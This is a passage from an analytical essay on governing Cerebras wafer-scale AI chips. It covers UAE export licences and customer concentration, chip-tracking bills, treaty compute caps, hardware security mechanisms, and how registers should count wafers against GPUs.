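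The distinction between exporting and renting may become less clear as Cerebras expands. It runs its own cloud from data centres in the United States and Canada and is preparing to add other countries, where it would have to export systems to itself before renting them out.

### From licences to approved companies

The US government has since removed many of the licensing requirements. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into country group A:5, which it uses for close partners. The UAE is the first Arab country in the group, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*.

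The UAE government and approved companies can now import advanced computing equipment without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 and its cloud company Core42 among the beneficiaries, along with American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. The exemption covers servers as well as chips, so it should include the CS-4. Freifeld doesn't mention MBZUAI, Cerebras's largest customer in 2025. The university may qualify as part of the government or as an approved organisation. If it doesn't, Cerebras will still need its licences to supply the university.

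The Commerce Department justified the change mainly by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. It also pointed to trade and Emirati investment in the United States. None of these reasons concerns the security of data centres, although the department may have examined their security when it chose which companies to approve.

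For approved companies, BIS now mainly vets the buyer rather than each shipment. A licence lets BIS decide which systems a customer receives and on what terms, but under the exemption G42 can order more CS-4s without a new decision by BIS. Unless the exemption has anti-diversion terms similar to those in Cerebras's licences, those shipments may not be subject to any. Sending the systems on to China would still require a licence.

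The November rule restored older licence requirements for groups of countries that had included the UAE. The 2023 version of those requirements did not apply to any country that was also in group A:5. If BIS kept that exception, the UAE's new status should exempt it from the restored requirements.

### Objections in Congress

Members of Congress worried about G42's links to China before Cerebras tried to go public. In a January 2024 letter, Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 over alleged ties to Chinese companies and the Chinese military. G42 denied the allegations. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips.

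In July 2026 critics turned to the Trump administration's motives. Under the new rule, the administration will "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible national security risks.

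Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the change inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. Closer ties could give American officials more influence over how Emirati data centres operate. But Core42 benefits directly from the exemption, and the argument holds only if the US uses that influence after giving up the power to refuse individual shipments to approved companies.

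### When one group of customers provides most of the revenue

G42 and MBZUAI, which Cerebras treats as related parties in its accounts, together provided 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. G42's share fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but MBZUAI provided another 62%. The two spent about $439 million in 2025, over three-quarters more than the roughly $247 million that G42 alone spent the year before. A regulator that looked only at G42 would have seen G42's purchases halve and missed the overall increase.

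Billing addresses also don't reliably show where Cerebras systems are located. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* reports that revenue from customers billed in the United States fell from $282.7 million in 2024 to $187.6 million in 2025. The 2024 figure was 97% of all revenue, so Cerebras must have billed most of G42's purchases to an American address. In 2025 it billed about $322 million abroad, close to the $316 million it earned from MBZUAI. The university therefore probably paid from abroad, but its systems could be in the United States or the UAE.

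This concentration makes some kinds of oversight easier. BIS has only a few buyers to vet, and Cerebras knows them well. An inspector could check most of the company's foreign sales by visiting two organisations' sites, which would be impossible for a chipmaker that sells through many distributors.

However, Cerebras has much to lose from enforcing the rules. If it had reported a serious violation by G42 or MBZUAI in 2025 and BIS had revoked the licences, Cerebras could have lost most of its revenue. MBZUAI also accounted for 78% of what customers owed Cerebras at the end of that year. BIS would have faced a similar problem, because penalising the customer could have badly damaged an American chipmaker. Inspections by someone who doesn't depend on the sales would be more reliable than reports from the seller.

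OpenAI's contract should make Cerebras less dependent on the UAE. Cerebras's core revenue more than doubled to $210 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Cerebras (2026), and its cloud business nearly quadrupled. If G42 and MBZUAI had kept spending at their 2025 average of about $110 million a quarter, they would have accounted for roughly half of that core revenue. A 2026 quarterly report from Cerebras still lists both among its significant customers. As their share falls, Cerebras will risk less revenue by reporting a violation, but it will also depend more on OpenAI, whose contract prevents it from selling some products to certain competitors.

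## What to count and secure: die, package or wafer

Cerebras's licences for the UAE list customers and system models, but several proposals would have governments track or limit the hardware itself, through registers of chips, location checks, security circuits inside accelerators and international caps on computing power. Each proposal needs a rule for what counts as one chip. The rule matters little for an Nvidia H100, which has one processor die in one package, but a WSE-3 could count as one chip or as 84 printed fields, and a Dojo tile as one chip or as 25.

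### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to stop smugglers from sending AI chips to China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Congress was still negotiating over the act in mid-November, and a final text was expected in December.

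The amendment covers any "integrated circuit, computer, or other product" under 3A090, 4A090 and related export-control entries that its maker designed or marketed for data centres. The Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported product. A WSE-3 is a covered circuit, and the CS-3 that contains it is a covered computer. A CS-4 with three wafers could therefore appear in the record as one product (the computer), three (the wafers) or four (the computer and its wafers).

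The amendment would also cover a Dojo tile, either as one entry or as 25, one for each die. A SoW-X assembly could likewise be counted as a whole or by die. If each of its dies fell below the 3A090 thresholds, the record might have one entry or none, although the amendment's extension to "substantially similar items" could fill that gap.

Exporters could satisfy the amendment with on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that controls the hardware, or "ping" location checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the device is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

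The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A ping locates only the part holding the secret key that signs the reply. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras's wafers connect to Ethernet through separate cards, which a technician can replace in the field on the CS-4. If the key were on a card, a customer could leave that card at the approved site and run the wafer elsewhere with a new card. To prevent this, the key would have to be in the wafer, or a seal would have to tie the wafer to its card. The government couldn't make Cerebras add a key to the silicon, because the amendment forbids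 it from requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks.

Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. One test in the Senate Banking Committee's text covers chips whose DRAM bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth total at least 1,700 gigabytes per second. An H100 exceeds that figure with its memory bandwidth alone, and a single D1 die exceeds it with the links on its edges. SoW-X would exceed it many times over. A WSE-3 falls far below it because it has no DRAM and its external links are slow, so only a test of computing power would cover it.

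### Converting wafers into H100s

Treaty proposals usually limit total computing power instead of the number of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They define an H100-equivalent as 989 teraflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, or a TPP of 15,824.

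Countries would have to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second.

One WSE-3 equals 15.8 H100s, about 1% short of the limit, so its owner could keep it in an undeclared building. Raising its clock speed by 2% would put it over the limit. The 15.8 figure depends on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the dense speed. With the ten-to-one sparse-to-dense ratio that Cerebras used for the WSE-2, the wafer would equal 12.6 H100s. In practice, being just under the limit would help only someone who bought a single system. A CS-3 rack holds two, according to ServeTheHome, and together they equal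 nearly 32 H100s.

The conversion changes greatly if we compare memory instead of arithmetic. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The table shows how many H100s each processor equals by three measures.

| Processor | Dense 16-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 | 15.8 | 6,300 | 0.55 |
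| WSE-3 Turbo | 25–32 | 12,900 | 0.55 |
| Dojo tile | 9.2 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| SoW-X (planned) | About 90 | 18–43 | 27 |

The SoW-X figures are rough because they assume that TSMC's promise of 40 times the computing power is relative to a package like Nvidia's B200, and that each of the 60 HBM stacks supplies 1 to 2.4 terabytes per second. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* puts the WSE-3's memory bandwidth at 7,000 times the H100's instead of 6,300, because it rounds the H100's figure down to 3 terabytes per second.

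Converting wafers to GPUs by bandwidth overstates what a wafer can do, even for decode. Cerebras advertises the Turbo as having roughly 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. But Xie and colleagues expect a CS-4 to be only 20 to 40 times as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on leading models, giving each user nearly 4,000 tokens per second compared with 100 to 200. Converting by capacity understates what a wafer can do, because it counts a WSE-3 as half an H100, and a WSE-3 is plainly more useful than that.

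Scher and colleagues chose arithmetic speed because they mainly want to limit training, and it is the best of the three for that purpose. One unmonitored WSE-3 running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the draft requires approval for a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans training. A single wafer just under the limit therefore creates only a small loophole.

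The draft's memory limit, which is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small, unregistered groups of chips, is less suited to wafers. If "accelerator memory" means a wafer's SRAM, the limit allows 29 WSE-3s, and the computing limit would always apply first. But during training, the weights are stored outside the wafer, in MemoryX. A definition that included any memory from which the chip loads weights would cover MemoryX. A single SoW-X would exceed both limits.

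### One fleet, several totals

Suppose four operators each have the computing power of about 1,010 H100s but use different hardware. The table shows what a register would record for each, leaving out memory dies and the tiles' input and output dies.

| Measure | H100s | WSE-3s | Dojo tiles | SoW-X assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages, tiles or wafers | 1,010 | 64 | 110 | 11 |
| Processor dies or printed fields | 1,010 | 5,376 | 2,750 | About 330 |
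| TPP | 16 million | 16 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| H100-equivalents by memory capacity | 1,010 | 35 | 15 | About 300 |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 1,010 | 401,000 | 115,000 | 200–470 |

A cap on packaged units would strongly favour wafers. A country allowed 1,000 units could own 1,000 H100s, or 1,000 Turbo wafers with the computing power of 25,000 to 32,000 H100s. A cap of 1,000 dies would favour H100s instead, because 11 WSE-3s would use up 924 dies and provide only as much computing power as 174 H100s. A cap measured in TPP, or in H100-equivalents based on arithmetic speed, would treat the four fleets alike.

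A count that leaves out a manufacturer gives the wrong total, even if it uses a sound unit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates sales of AI chips from Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google, but not Cerebras. OpenAI's 750 megawatts could power about 17,000 Turbo wafers, not counting the power needed for cooling. Those wafers would match 430,000 to 540,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but only about 9,400 in memory capacity.

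### Security hardware

Other proposals would build controls into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes secure location reports and trustworthy measurements of the size of a chip's workload. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several designs for measuring work on the chip, using the H100 as an example.

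A design by Petrie scatters security blocks across the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, controls some of the chip's essential logic and checks for a valid licence. It also holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. On an H100, 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors.

This design would suit a Cerebras wafer well. The wafer's cores have about 4 million transistors each, so a block in every core would use about 1% of the wafer's transistors. A defect in a block would disable one core, which a spare could replace. The blocks could also be identical, as Cerebras's manufacturing requires, because they all store the same public keys and each generates its own random numbers. The main weakness, as Ansari notes, is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them.

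*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes combining a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks how the AI chip behaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the enclosure surrounds both processors and the AI chip might destroy itself if someone tampers with it.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. The delay should matter less on a wafer, because so little data leaves it. The slow connection makes wafers hard to join, but it would also make them easier to monitor. For each petaflop of dense 16-bit speed, a Turbo can send 10 to 12 gigabytes per second, compared with about 375 for a Rubin GPU over NVLink under Nvidia's reduced specifications (450 under the original ones) and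 about 2,000 for a Dojo tile.

But a wafer is much harder to enclose than a GPU. The enclosure would need openings for tens of kilowatts of power and a heavy flow of water, and technicians would still have to service the pumps and power supplies. A false alarm that destroyed a wafer would take away as much computing power as 16 to 32 H100s provide. An attacker who defeated one guarantee processor would gain control of the same amount.

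Assembled wafers give designers more choice about where to put the security hardware. A SoW-X designer could make the guarantee processor as a separate die, test it and mount it beside the others. But if several companies supplied the compute dies, each die might come with its own key and serial number. The register would need a rule for which die's key and serial number identify the assembly, and what to do if they conflict.

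Existing hardware is usually harder to secure because officials have to find it first. Cerebras has few customers, so finding its wafers would be relatively easy. The CS-4's replaceable network cards might also let inspectors add a guarantee processor without changing the wafer, but a customer could remove the processor just as easily. Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than perfect protection. A seal between the wafer and the card could meet that standard.

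New silicon will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips have the hardware. Cerebras has already designed the wafer for its 2027 system, so on that schedule the CS-6 is probably the first that could include the hardware.

Some proposed controls would also misclassify a wafer. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among chip-producing countries, with an audited register and, later, security features in the chips. Members could sell chips with limited networking to countries they wouldn't trust with normal ones. The idea is that a chip is much less dangerous if its owner can't join it to thousands of others. A WSE-3 already has slow links, so it might qualify, even though it does the work of 16 H100s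 without any network.

### Are wafers easier to govern?

Cerebras's supply chain is unusually easy to audit. TSMC makes all of its wafers, and Cerebras assembles the systems itself. Nearly every wafer is good enough for a server, according to Xie and colleagues, so an auditor could match the foundry's shipments to finished systems almost one for one. By contrast, dies near the reticle limit typically yield well below 50%, so a dishonest manufacturer could report a slightly lower yield and keep the unreported dies. A stolen wafer would also be useless without Cerebras's custom connector, power converters and cold plate, while a stolen GPU can work in a standard server.

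Power and cooling are weaker arguments. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, but 16 H100s in complete servers draw about 21, so the wafer is not much easier to detect from its power use. The difference is greater for newer GPUs, since four Rubins have about the same 16-bit speed as one WSE-3 and draw about 10 kilowatts. The CS-3's cooling is distinctive, but the CS-4's should be much more like that of Nvidia's racks.

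Wafers are easier to police than GPUs if inspectors count every one, but harder if they rely on samples. Suppose a thief removes as much computing power as 16 H100s from one of the fleets in the table above. If the fleet has 1,010 H100s, an inspector who checks a random tenth of them has an 82% chance of finding at least one of the 16 missing. If it has 64 wafers, the thief needs to take only one, and an inspector who checks six at random has a 9% chance of noticing. But checking all 64 wafers would always reveal the theft, and it takes less work than checking 101 GPUs.

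Inspectors also have to know that they are looking at the right wafer. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits, which could give a company time to move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. A company could also bring in borrowed hardware to replace what is missing. This was difficult with the CS-3, but the CS-4's wafers come in backpacks that slide out of the rack. A serial number on the backpack would not be enough to identify the wafer inside, which could have been swapped.

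The wafer's defects might solve this problem. Each wafer has 970,000 cores, and dozens of them are dead, in a random pattern. A cheat could disable more cores but couldn't repair the dead ones, so an inspector could record the pattern before shipment and test for it later. The test would have to run on software the inspector trusts, since the normal driver hides dead cores.

Only a few companies make HBM, so a common check is to estimate how many AI processors a country is building from the HBM it buys. This check misses wafer-scale processors because they rely on SRAM instead, although the foundry's records would still show them.

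On balance, Cerebras's wafers are probably easier to govern than GPUs today, mostly because Cerebras is a small company with one foundry and a few large customers. That advantage will shrink as the company grows, and SoW-X wouldn't have it, because TSMC plans to offer the packaging to any customer. The wafer itself has the lasting advantages of fewer units to inspect and less traffic to monitor.

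### Choosing a unit

The table compares four possible units. The Rubin column is for an NVL72 rack, and the third row uses an illustrative threshold of 1 terabyte per second in each direction.

| Unit | WSE-3 | Dojo tile | Rubin rack | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed die | 84 | 25 | 144 | Treats weak and strong dies alike |
| Package | 1 | 1 | 72 | One unit can equal 1 H100 or 90 |
| Everything joined by a fast fabric | 1 | Part of a larger unit | 1 | Changes with the threshold and the cables |
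| Total dense 16-bit speed | 15.8 H100s | 9.2 H100s | 291 H100s | Ignores memory and links |

Counting dies makes least sense for Cerebras, because nobody can remove one reticle field from a working wafer and use it. Counting dies also encourages designers to use fewer, larger ones. A package is closer to what people buy and move, but the term fits a WSE-3 badly because the wafer has no ordinary package and sits in a socket on a circuit board.

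A definition based on link speed reflects what makes a group of processors useful together, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 1 terabyte per second, a Rubin rack is one unit, but the previous generation's rack is 72 because each of its GPUs can send only 0.9 terabytes per second. An entire Dojo ExaPOD would be one unit with the computing power of 1,100 H100s. The 59 Turbo wafers that could run Kimi K3 would be 59 units, even though they work on a single model and together equal at least 1,500 H100s.

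A lower networking threshold also has problems. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. A WSE-3 has twelve connections of exactly 100 gigabits per second, so it would exceed the networking limit if officials added them up, but not if they measured each one separately. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at 25 gigabits per second, which makes almost every data centre a single cluster. That suits a treaty meant to catch every large group of chips, but a cluster defined this way can't serve as a unit for a register.

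Total computing power is the hardest measure to manipulate by cutting or joining silicon, but it omits memory and depends on the manufacturer's specifications. Cerebras doubled the computing power of the WSE-3 without changing the silicon, so a register would need to record the highest speed that the installed power and cooling allow, and be updated whenever either changes.

Regulators can count the operations used to train a model instead of defining a chip. The EU's AI Act does this, with extra obligations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari points out that it relies on developers' own figures. A meter on the chip could check those figures, but it could record far less work for a wafer than for a GPU training the same model unless it allowed for the multiplications by zero that the wafer skips.

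A register and a cap can use different units. A register should list the smallest assembly that could be removed and run elsewhere, which for these machines means a GPU module, a Cerebras wafer, a Dojo tile or a SoW-X assembly. A cap should add up the dense computing power of everything on the register. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, because it adds up the TPP of each chip and requires countries to list serial numbers and interconnects. To work for wafers, it would also have to require the amount and speed of all the memory each processor uses, including SRAM. Cerebras would also have to report its dense speed to regulators, even if it didn't advertise the figure.
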